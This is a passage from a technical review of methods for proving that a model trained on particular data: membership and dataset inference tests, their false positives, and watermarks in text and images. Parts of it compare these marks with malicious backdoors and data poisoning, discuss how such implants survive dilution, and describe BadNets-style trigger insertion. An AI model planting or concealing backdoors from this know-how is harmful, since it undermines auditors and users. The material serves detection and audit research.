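The original evaluation on CIFAR-10 used the collection's 50,000 training images as the owner's private data and its 10,000 test images as the public data. Szyller and colleagues point out that the public images were used both to train the regressor, as examples of unseen images, and to train the independent model, which was supposed to show the test's false positive rate. This overlap probably protected the independent model from a false accusation. The model should have had wide margins on the public images because it had trained on them, and the test counts the opposite pattern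 as evidence of theft.

Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 training images in half, then trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. They left the public images and the rest of the published code unchanged, and used ten private images per test. The table gives p-values averaged over five runs.

| Model | Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
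| Owner's model | The owner's half | 10<sup>-18</sup> | 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| Independent model | The other half | 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10<sup>-2</sup> |
| Independent model, as in the original evaluation | The public test images | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test flagged a model that had never trained on any of the owner's images. When Szyller and colleagues increased the number of private images from 10 to 100, the false accusation became stronger. They also tried giving the regressor more training data and making it larger, but the p-values for the independent model on CIFAR-10 were still about 10<sup>-11</sup> and 10<sup>-7</sup>.

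They explain the false positives by arguing that models trained on data from the same distribution have similar margins. This accounts for the resemblance between the independent model and the owner's, but not for the difference between the independent model's scores on the owner's half and on the public images. The independent model had trained on neither set, so if the two had been interchangeable, its scores on them would have differed only by chance, and more images would not have made the difference more significant. Some other difference between the sets, perhaps in how they were collected or processed, must have influenced the scores.

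The test can also miss real theft. Szyller and colleagues trained models on the owner's data, and the test failed to detect them, with p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Evading detection reduced the models' accuracy by 6 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

### Membership tests that detected dates

Membership inference is harder for large language models than for small image classifiers, because a language model often trains on each text only once, among trillions of tokens. Several methods still seemed to work. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the least predictable tokens in a passage. A text that the model trained on should contain fewer tokens with very low probability.

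In its inventors' tests, Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the tested models could have trained on, with articles written too late for them to have trained on. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random training text (a member) above a random text from outside the training set (a non-member), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

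In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) repeated the test without the difference in dates. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile comes with validation texts from the same sources, which its users keep out of training. When the researchers compared Wikipedia articles from the training and validation parts, the AUC fell to about 0.5. It also varied between 0.4 and 0.7 across random samples of the Pile.

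They then replaced the older articles in WikiMIA with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation split. The models had trained on neither set, so a real membership test should have found no difference. Min-K% again had an AUC of 0.7, so it had been distinguishing older articles from newer ones, whether or not the models had trained on them.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers could reliably separate members from non-members without querying the model. Researchers can therefore check a benchmark by running a classifier that sees only the texts. If it can tell the two groups apart, a membership test's success on that benchmark is weak evidence that the test detects training data.

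The problem remains in recent work on post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve tasks. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on more than 2.5 million examples in three stages. For each stage they held out random examples, so the non-members came from the same distribution as the members. The best of 13 detection methods had an average AUC of only 0.558. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, they compared question-answering texts with mathematics texts, none of which the model had trained on. A score based on the model's ordinary prediction loss separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949.

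Small experiments can also mislead because a method may work less well when the training data is larger. When Zhang, Liu and Wei increased the training data from 20,000 examples to a million but kept the same members in it, the AUC of one method fell from 0.927 to 0.517. A method that works on a small fine-tuned model may therefore fail on a commercial one.

The training stage mattered too. The best method reached an AUC of 0.758 on question answering after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. After the two later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, its AUC for the data used in those stages was close to 0.5. Imitation raises the probability of particular texts, which is what these scores measure.

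### Combining weak scores over a thousand passages

Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models by combining scores that each give weak evidence of whether a text was in the training data. In their running example, a writer suspects that a company trained a model on her books. She gives an arbiter two sets of passages, published text that may be in the training data and unpublished text of the same kind that can't be. The arbiter needs access to the model's scores for these passages.

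The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every passage. Some are versions of Min-K%. Others compare the model's loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, with another language model's loss, or with the model's own loss on a copy of the passage altered with typing errors or synonyms. No single score worked on all kinds of text, so the arbiter uses half of the passages to fit a linear regression that gives each score a weight. The arbiter then applies those weights to the other half, up to 1,000 passages from each set, and compares the two sets' average scores with a t-test.

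On the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the test detected the training data for all 20 parts of the Pile at a p-value threshold of 0.1. Many p-values were around 10<sup>-30</sup> or lower. For more than half of the parts, the test needed only about 100 passages. To check for false positives, Maini and colleagues compared one half of the validation texts with the other half, and found none in any of the 20 parts.

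That check was less demanding than it sounds. Each half contained only 500 texts, so a small accidental difference between them was less likely to be significant. Maini and colleagues also repeated each test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>10</sub>), which made false positives unlikely. Ten p-values of 0.1 become 0.65 under this rule, so the test flags a model only if nearly every split gives strong evidence. Most importantly, the two halves came from the same distribution by design, which a real writer can't easily arrange.

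Suppose a membership score has an AUC of 0.558, and the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width. The two averages then differ by about 0.21 standard deviations. With 1,000 passages in each set, even this small difference would typically give a p-value of about two in a million. The main weakness of dataset inference is that the p-value would be just as small if the same difference came from the subject or date of the passages.

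### The missing comparison text

Maini and colleagues suggest that a writer could use rejected drafts as the unseen text. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed adding a random nine-digit number to each news article, object that a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure. A model might therefore predict the final version more accurately than the drafts, even without having trained on it.

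Another approach compares texts from just before the model's training cutoff with texts from just after it, so that the two sets differ little in date. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected texts from the source being tested long before the official cutoff. In that case, none of the tested texts would be in the training data, and the test would miss the developer's use of older texts from the same source.

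Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the data is split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided 1,400 posts by a single blogger into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group, then tested whether it had been trained on the second, using the third as the unseen comparison. It had been trained on neither, but the test wrongly indicated that it had been trained on the second. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with more. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the second and third groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

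Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to the posts' different subjects. The t-test assumes independent draws, but passages from one post share its subject and vocabulary. Taking more passages from the same posts lowers the p-value without making the two groups more alike.

They solve this by generating the comparison text. They cut the writer's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model on some of them. This model then generates new endings for the remaining passages from their beginnings. The real endings are the suspect text, and the generated ones are the comparison text, which the suspect model can't have trained on. A classifier could tell real from generated text with an AUC of 0.99 when they used GPT-4 paraphrases instead, compared with 0.52 for the new endings.

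Since some difference remains, they train two classifiers to separate real from generated endings. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the model never trained on the real text, the scores should not help, so the test checks whether the second classifier does significantly better than the first. On the blog posts, it gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not.

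On 16 parts of the Pile, a p-value threshold of 0.05 separated every training set from every unseen set. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used for their language-model test.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) independently tests how well both methods detect whether a developer trained a model on a benchmark, a set of test questions that should stay out of training. It also tests a third method, which checks whether showing a model other examples from a dataset helps it predict the next one. Across 25 models, the three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. The table shows some of the results for the two versions of dataset inference, at a threshold of 0.1.

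| Comparison text and setting | Training sets flagged | Unseen sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real unseen text, Pythia models and the Pile | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Real text from the other part of each benchmark, OLMo 2 models | 3 of 3 | 6 of 15 |
| Generated text based on 2,000 documents, Pythia and the Pile | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Generated text based on nearly all the available documents, Pythia and the Pile | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

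The first two rows report results from the same test. In the first, the unseen text came from the same distribution as the training text, and the test produced no false positives. In the second, Zarzecki and colleagues compared the training and test parts of three benchmarks. The OLMo 2 models had trained on only one of these, a set of school mathematics problems, but the test flagged the training parts of all three at every model size, probably because the two parts of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction.

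Generated text avoided false positives only when the generator had plenty of text to learn from. When it had 2,000 documents, a classifier could easily recognise the generated text, and the test did worse than a rule that never flags anything. This seriously limits the test's use for most writers and for an auditor who has only a few suspicious documents.

### Correcting for differences between the two sets

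*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as one of cause and effect. It defines memorisation as the effect that including an example in the training data has on the model's score for that example. A researcher who trains many models and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to include the example is running a randomised trial. Somebody who tests a finished model is like a doctor who compares patients who chose a treatment with patients who didn't, when the two groups may have differed from the start.

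Their correction comes from medical statistics. They train a classifier to estimate, from an example's content alone, the probability π that it is a member. They then give each non-member the weight

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Compared with a non-member with π = 0.5, one with π = 0.8, which looks like a typical member, counts four times as much, and one with π = 0.2 counts a quarter as much. After weighting, the non-members as a group resemble the members, so any remaining difference in the model's scores is more likely to come from training.

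To test this, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The uncorrected AUC was above 0.95, because the two administrations use different language. The correction lowered it to about 0.6, close to the result with unused Biden titles as non-members. On CIFAR-10 images, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 for non-members from the same distribution. For a large Pythia model, it removed most of the apparent memorisation of scientific papers and computer code.

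The correction needs some overlap between the groups. If every member predates 2023 and every non-member is recognisably newer, no weighting can make the groups alike. The correction also accounts only for differences that the classifier can detect. Even and colleagues designed it to measure how well a membership test performs on texts whose status is known, so an actual dispute still requires suitable comparison text.

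### Training on a text and training on something similar

Even with a perfect comparison text, the test could mistake training on material about a text for training on the text itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every passage of the books from the training data. The model will still predict the real text better than a version with the other name, because it was trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. To find out how a clean model would behave, one would have to replace the name everywhere on the web and retrain the model.

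This confusion also affects tests of single examples. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag examples that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. They concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on. Independent developers can easily end up with similar data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic data from the same vendor.

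An owner who planted a random key avoids most of this trouble, because nobody else has a reason to write about the key. An auditor looking for a malicious implant has no such key. Dataset inference could help only if the auditor had suspected poisoned documents to test, since the method tests a given dataset and can't search for an unknown one. The auditor would also need harmless documents that resemble the poisoned ones in every other way, which are hard to obtain without knowing how the attacker wrote the poisoned ones.

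A positive result would still be ambiguous. If security researchers had published articles that quote the attacker's trigger phrase, a model trained on those articles might predict the poisoned documents unusually well without having trained on any of them. In a copyright case, that error would lead to a false accusation. More importantly for an auditor, even a correct result would not establish whether the model had acquired the behaviour that the attacker wanted. A model can train on poisoned documents without acquiring it, as Souly and colleagues found with 100 documents.

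## Statistical marks in text and how well language models retain them

Dataset inference is difficult because the owner must find unseen text that matches her own. If she hasn't published her text yet, she can avoid this search by choosing the published version at random and keeping the alternatives for comparison, as with the nine-digit numbers in news articles. Later designs hide the random choice in ordinary wording, and a few let her test a model using only its output.

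### Random character sequences

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, appended the same secret string of random characters to every document in a collection. To test a model, the collection's owner computes the model's average loss on that string and on many other random strings of the same length, which requires score access. The researchers report the gap as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the secret string's loss and the average for the others. In their tests, a threshold of −2 keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

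The experiments used small models trained on parts of the Pile, with each document shown once. The model's loss on the watermark string fell as the number of marked documents increased, but fell little further beyond about 200. Lengthening the string made the same drop in loss easier to distinguish, because an average over more tokens varies less and the losses on the comparison strings were therefore closer together.

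Wei and colleagues' evidence from a large model comes from hashes that nobody had planted as marks. A hash is a random-looking string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file or message. Programmers often paste hashes into questions on the StackExchange websites, and those questions went into the training data of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues counted how often each hash occurred in the training data, then compared the model's loss on that hash with its loss on random strings of the same form.

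Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times reliably passed the threshold, but some needed far fewer occurrences. One 128-digit hash that occurred 12 times in a corpus of 341 billion tokens stood out by about ten standard deviations, while 32-digit hashes gave strong results only after more than 100 occurrences. Two long hashes occurred often but gave weak results because nearly all their occurrences were in one document and appeared in few training batches. The figure of 90 is therefore a rough estimate from uncontrolled data.

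Anyone who cleans the data can spot a random string and delete it. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, a change readers can't see. Unlike random strings, these marks weakened when several owners used the method at once, since most words have only a few lookalike spellings and training soon exposes a model to nearly all of them. Lookalikes also make text harder for models to process. When Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, put them into a quiz benchmark, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 68.9% to 44.3%.

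### Green-list watermarks

A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities and drawing the next token. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a way to watermark text so that people could later recognise it as machine-written. Before each token, a function combines a secret key with the preceding tokens (the window, often two tokens long) and uses the result to pick a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The generator then adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the green tokens. Each window has its own green list, so the text doesn't overuse any particular word. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

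In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text acquires a faint preference for the same green tokens. The preference appears only after windows that occurred in the watermarked training text, because the green lists for different windows are independent. Running the ordinary watermark detector on arbitrary output from the model therefore reveals very little.

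They got a much stronger signal from a test they call reading mode. The owner feeds watermarked text through the suspect model, records the token the model rates most likely to come next at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are green. She counts each combination of window and token only once, since repeated combinations can make even a clean model look marked. The test needs the model's top prediction at every position. Anyone with access to the model's weights or scores can get these predictions directly, while a tester with text-only access would have to send a separate query for each token.

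Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) later measured the count in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They had a language model reword exam questions with the watermark switched on. One reworded question was "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green, against 50% expected by chance. They then pretrained a model with a billion parameters and showed it a whole set of these school science questions 16 times. In reading mode, 53% of the roughly 47,000 predictions they scored were green.

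If the model were clean, each prediction would have an even chance of being green. The expected count would be 23,500, with a standard deviation of ½√47,000, or about 108. The observed count was about 24,910, so

$$z=\frac{24{,}910-23{,}500}{108}\approx 13,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 10<sup>-38</sup>. A share of 53% looks like nothing in a short sample. In 100 predictions it means 53 green tokens instead of 50, with a p-value of about 0.3, and in 1,000 predictions the p-value is still only 0.03. The text was heavily marked and the model only lightly, and the owner makes up for the difference by counting tens of thousands of tokens.

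The 2024 experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs of instructions and answers. A watermarked Llama 2 chat model generated the 100,000 marked pairs, about 14 million tokens. When 5% of the data was watermarked, reading mode gave a p-value below 10<sup>-5</sup>, even though the owner tested with watermarked text that the model had never seen. With text-only access, she needed about 10% watermarked data and roughly 10,000 queries for the same confidence.

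### Watermarked rewordings

In STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues combined the green list with unpublished alternatives. A language model rewords each document several times, using a different watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. Later she measures the suspect model's perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) on all the versions, which requires score access. For each document, she subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the public one. A paired t-test then checks whether the differences are negative on average.

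The private versions largely solve the problem of missing comparison text because they have the same subject, date and kind of author as the public version. A simple word-counting classifier could tell human-written originals from rewordings on four of five datasets, with an AUC above 0.8, but did no better than chance at telling apart rewordings made with different keys.

To test the method, Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, with reworded versions of four benchmarks mixed in. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. The table shows the p-values.

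| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, compared with private rewordings | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Dataset inference, compared with other unseen questions | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| STAMP without pairing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| STAMP with unwatermarked rewordings | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| STAMP | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |

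Pairing matters a lot because some questions are harder to predict than others, and subtracting within each question removes that variation. Watermarking the rewordings made the p-values roughly 20 to 200 times smaller. This is probably because the watermark makes the wording a little less predictable, and earlier research had linked less predictable text to stronger memorisation.

The test worked with about 600 questions, and using more than five private versions helped only slightly. It also detected 500 research abstracts (p about 10<sup>-12</sup>) and 44 posts from a newsletter (p = 0.002). Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rewordings of abstracts the researchers had written. The researchers accepted or preferred 28 of the 40 rewordings and wanted edits to the other 12. The experiments found no false positives, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*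 later measured more false positives on clean models than the method's threshold should allow.

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that also rewords the dataset but works with text-only access. TRACE uses SynthID-Text, a watermark developed at Google DeepMind. To choose each token, the generator draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, using pseudo-random scores derived from the key to decide the winners. Averaged over all possible keys, the tournament leaves every token's probability unchanged, so the watermark has no overall effect on style.

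The owner later sends the dataset's questions to the suspect model and scores the answers with her key. She discards tokens that another model can easily predict. When only one word fits, the watermark could hardly have influenced the choice during rewording, so these tokens mostly add noise. A clean model's scores should average one half.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on four question-and-answer datasets. The p-values for the twelve combinations ranged from 0.05 to about 10<sup>-172</sup>. The signal in the medical dataset was still very strong when they watermarked only half the training examples. None of the twelve tests on models not trained on the marked data gave a p-value below 0.10.

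However, five of the twelve p-values for the clean models were 1.00 and another was 0.98. The p-values of a well-calibrated test should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the clean models' scores evidently differed from one half by more than the formula allows. In this case the scores were too low, which protects against false positives, but another key could presumably make them too high. A p-value like 10<sup>-172</sup> therefore indicates a strong signal but isn't believable as an exact probability.

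### Word pairs

The remaining design leaves most of the wording unchanged. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* draws 250 random pairs of fairly common words from the dataset as the key. GPT-5 then edits the examples so that the two words of a pair appear together more often. It adds a word when its partner is already present or removes a word whose partner is missing, and it leaves the example alone if the edit would change the meaning. In a question about protecting animal habitats, for instance, it added "people" and "planet" and removed "activity" and "animals". The first of three rounds of editing added about one word per example and removed about two.

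The owner can test a model using only text it generates. She asks it for 20,000 new exam questions and measures how strongly each pair of words is correlated in them. A pair passes if its correlation is at least 0.03 higher than in her original dataset, and she checks whether her secret pairs pass more often than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of all pairs pass. She would then expect 12 or 13 of her 250 secret pairs to pass, and if 25 did, the p-value would be about 0.0009.

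SLIM, another design from 2026, trains the model on pairs of texts that open almost identically but continue very differently, which leaves the model unusually uncertain where the texts diverge. The method distorts the meaning of the text, so it doesn't suit benchmarks.

The word-pair study compared three text-only tests by fine-tuning four models for three passes over 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Repeating this with five random keys gave 15 runs per model. The table shows how many runs had a p-value below 0.05.

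| Model | Word pairs | TRACE | Green list, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| All | 58 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

At this threshold a test would flag about three of 60 clean models, so the text-only green-list test hardly works here. TRACE did much worse than in the paper that introduced it, which reported p-values of about 10<sup>-7</sup> on two of the same three benchmarks, though most of its experiments used different models and larger training sets. The comparison also somewhat favours the word pairs, because GPT-5 made the edits for that method while a much smaller Llama model did the rewording for the other two. Those two couldn't use GPT-5 because its interface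 doesn't give users the control over sampling that the watermarks require.

More access helped the green list considerably. In reading mode, its median p-value was below 0.05 in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 7 for STAMP and all 12 for the word pairs. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, reading mode gave p-values around 10<sup>-8</sup>, far smaller than those for the word pairs. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it failed on two of the three benchmarks.

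All of these results come from fine-tuning runs in which the marked questions were the only training data. Nobody has yet tested the word pairs in pretraining, where marked text would be a tiny part of the data.

### Watermark tests and loss tests on the same trials

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether watermarking a dataset benefits its owner. The researchers used 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so their content could not be in a model's other training data. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and reworded each group with a green-list watermark under its own key. Then they fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 131 million tokens each. For each model trained on watermarked documents, they trained a clean counterpart on the original versions.

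The watermark test ran in reading mode. The loss-based tests, included for comparison, measured how well the models predicted the original documents. The table shows results for 16 groups of about 94 documents each. Each AUC is based on 96 trials with the group in the training data and 96 without it.

| Passes over the group | Its share of training tokens | Watermark test, documents read singly | Watermark test, documents read as in training | Loss test |
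|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.42% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain loss test was close to perfect after a single pass, while the watermark test needed about eight passes. The middle columns differ because trainers join documents end to end and cut them into long blocks. A model's predictions for a document depend on what came before it in the block, so the signal is stronger when the tester reproduces those blocks. A real owner doesn't know how the trainer arranged the data, so they would get the weaker result.

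Kirchenbauer and colleagues then moved to training runs of about 10 billion tokens, with half of the documents marked using one key and half using another. Some runs continued training the finished Qwen3 model, while others started from random weights. The next table gives the base-10 logarithm of the watermark test's p-value for different schedules of inserting the marked text, with documents read one at a time.

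| Passes | Share of training tokens | Continued training | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | −0.9 to −1.3 | −0.4 to −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.02% | −1.3 to −1.6 | −0.9 to −1.6 |
| 8 | 0.04% | −1.8 | −3.3 to −4.0 |
| 16 | 0.08% | −2.1 to −3.8 | −31 to −48 |

The entries near −1.6 nominally pass the 5% threshold, but in the continued runs one of the two keys also gave unusually low p-values on clean models. When documents were read one at a time, the watermark test perfectly separated marked from clean models in only one of the ten continued schedules, the one with 16 passes. The loss test separated them perfectly in all but a few of the single-pass schedules. These comparisons are coarse because each schedule had only two marked and two clean models.

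Owners still have reason to use watermarks instead of just measuring the loss. AUC measures how well a score ranks many models, some trained on the documents and some not, and the models here all came from the same family and had nearly identical training. An owner in a dispute has one suspect model and no otherwise identical model trained without her documents. To judge the suspect model's loss, she would need comparison text, as in dataset inference, whereas a watermark's random key gives a p-value without any. Kirchenbauer and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and add that the best loss-based tests also require the owner to train reference models.

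This comparison unfortunately left out STAMP, which is really a loss test with a random key. Like the loss tests here, and unlike the green-list count, STAMP detected text after a single pass. A loss test checks whether the model has retained these particular documents, while the green-list count measures whether training has shifted its top prediction towards a green token. A model may show a noticeable drop in loss on a document well before its top predictions change.

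### Repetition and share

Repetition has the most consistent effect. In the pretraining experiments with reworded exam questions, Sander and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens and inserted three benchmarks 4, 8 or 16 times. The table shows the logarithm of the p-value, with the gain in benchmark accuracy in brackets.

| Passes | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | ARC-Easy (112,000) | MMLU subset (325,000) |
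|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −1.2 (+3.1 points) | −3.0 (+4.3) | −5.7 (+5.1) |
| 8 | −4.5 (+9.9) | −5.5 (+9.5) | below −12 (+10.2) |
| 16 | below −12 (+24.9) | below −12 (+18.2) | below −12 (+23.5) |

After eight passes the model had gained about 10 points on each benchmark, but the evidence was much stronger for the largest one because a larger dataset has more tokens to count. After four passes the smallest benchmark was not detected, although the model had already gained three points from it.

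Repetition also explains why different windows worked best in the two green-list studies. In the 2024 experiments, shorter windows worked far better because short combinations recur more often and the model learns them better. With all the training text marked, the logarithm of the p-value was −43.7 for a window of one token, −10.2 for two and −1.4 for four. On the exam questions, two tokens worked better than one. The questions contain so little text that there are few distinct combinations, and each counts only once, so a window of one token left 28,000 predictions to score, compared with 47,000 for a window of two.

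The effect of dilution is less settled. The word-pair study mixed its 1,000 marked questions with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 unmarked research paper abstracts, so only the marked share changed. These are the median p-values for ARC-Challenge over five keys.

| Model | No dilution | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
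| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The test detected the mark in all four models at 3.3%, in three at 1.6% and in two at 0.7%, though only barely in one of those two. The p-value for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was smaller at 3.3% than with no dilution, which suggests how much a median of five runs can vary.

This differs sharply from what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents mattered and their share hardly did. One possible explanation is that a backdoor's trigger is rare. Ordinary text almost never contains it, so further training doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. Common words such as "people" and "planet" occur everywhere, and every unmarked document pulls their correlation back towards normal. But rarity can't fully explain the difference.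 Wei and colleagues kept the number of documents containing their random string at 256 as they enlarged the training set, and a model with 70 million parameters gradually lost the string, although it occurred nowhere else. A model with 410 million parameters retained it almost perfectly. With STAMP, too, the evidence weakened as the corpus grew to 4 billion tokens, then stayed roughly level up to 6 billion.

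If rare triggers resist dilution better than faint statistical marks, figures like those for the word pairs understate how well a malicious backdoor would survive in a large training set. Those figures give little evidence of how easily an auditor would find it.

### Model size and stage of training

Larger models generally retain marks better, as the random strings and the diluted word pairs both show. In Sander and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 4 passes to gain about 6 points on the MMLU questions, while models with 360 million and 135 million parameters needed 8 and 16. All three then gave a p-value of around 10<sup>-5</sup>. Model size seems to matter mainly because it affects how much the model memorises, and it may hardly matter where exposure is heavy. In the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, which used only marked text, models with 7 and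 13 billion parameters gave almost the same result.

How the model is trained also affects how detectable the marks are. In those experiments, Sander and colleagues scored 10,000 predictions from a model fine-tuned on marked text and got a p-value of about 10<sup>-32</sup>. The p-value was 10<sup>-58</sup> with a learning rate ten times higher, 10<sup>-21</sup> with one pass through the data instead of three, and 10<sup>-11</sup> when they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights commonly used to save memory.

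The large gap between continued training and training from scratch in the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is harder to explain. A finished model's word probabilities are already mostly settled, so a slight bias in new text may seldom change its top prediction. If so, fine-tuning experiments could understate how well a model retains marks from pretraining. They could also overstate it, because marked text is usually much more concentrated in fine-tuning data. In the runs from scratch, a single pass over the marked text left a stronger trace late in training than early, at least when the tester reproduced the training blocks.

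### Access and knowing where to look

The 2024 experiments also tested how detection depends on the tester's knowledge of the training text, separately from the level of access. With 5% of the data marked and reading mode available, Sander and colleagues varied the share of the owner's test text that the model had trained on. The p-value was about 10<sup>-6</sup> when that share was 0.1%, 10<sup>-16</sup> at 5%, and below 10<sup>-30</sup> at 10%. An owner who knew exactly which text the model had used could detect a mark in 1% of the data with a p-value below 10<sup>-10</sup>, even with text-only access.

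In another experiment they fine-tuned a model entirely on watermarked English text and then tested it with text-only access, prompting it with the openings of Wikipedia articles. Most of the evidence disappeared when the prompts were in another language. With 250,000 tokens scored in each language, the p-value was below 10<sup>-50</sup> in English but between about 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-2</sup> in four other languages. The tester had the right key throughout, whereas an auditor who suspects an implant has to choose prompts without knowing the language, the subject or the key.

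## Watermarks built as backdoors

Most of the text marks described so far shift a model's word choices only slightly, so their owners need thousands of predictions to detect them. A backdoor watermark instead teaches the model a definite response to a secret trigger, as an attacker's backdoor does. These marks differ from attacks mainly in purpose, so they are the most direct comparison with malicious implants.

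### The first backdoor watermark

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, marked image datasets with two published attacks, BadNets and a version with a fainter trigger. They added a white square or a black line to 5% of the images and relabelled those images as one target class. Classifiers trained on the marked datasets lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. They assigned between 74% and 99.5% of images with the trigger to the target class, depending on the dataset, the model and the trigger.

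To test a model, the owner needs score access. She takes *m* images from another class and records how much the trigger raises the probability of the target class for each one. If the average rise is $\bar d$ and its standard deviation across images is *s*, she computes

$$t=\frac{\bar d-\alpha}{s/\sqrt{m}},$$

where α is a margin that she chooses in advance. Li and colleagues used 100 images and a margin of 0.5. Suppose the average rise is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.4 (figures invented for this example). The result then lies six standard errors above the margin, so a trigger that fails on a quarter of the images still gives overwhelming evidence. In the experiments, the test succeeded in all 100 repetitions for each of 16 combinations of dataset, model, attack and trigger.

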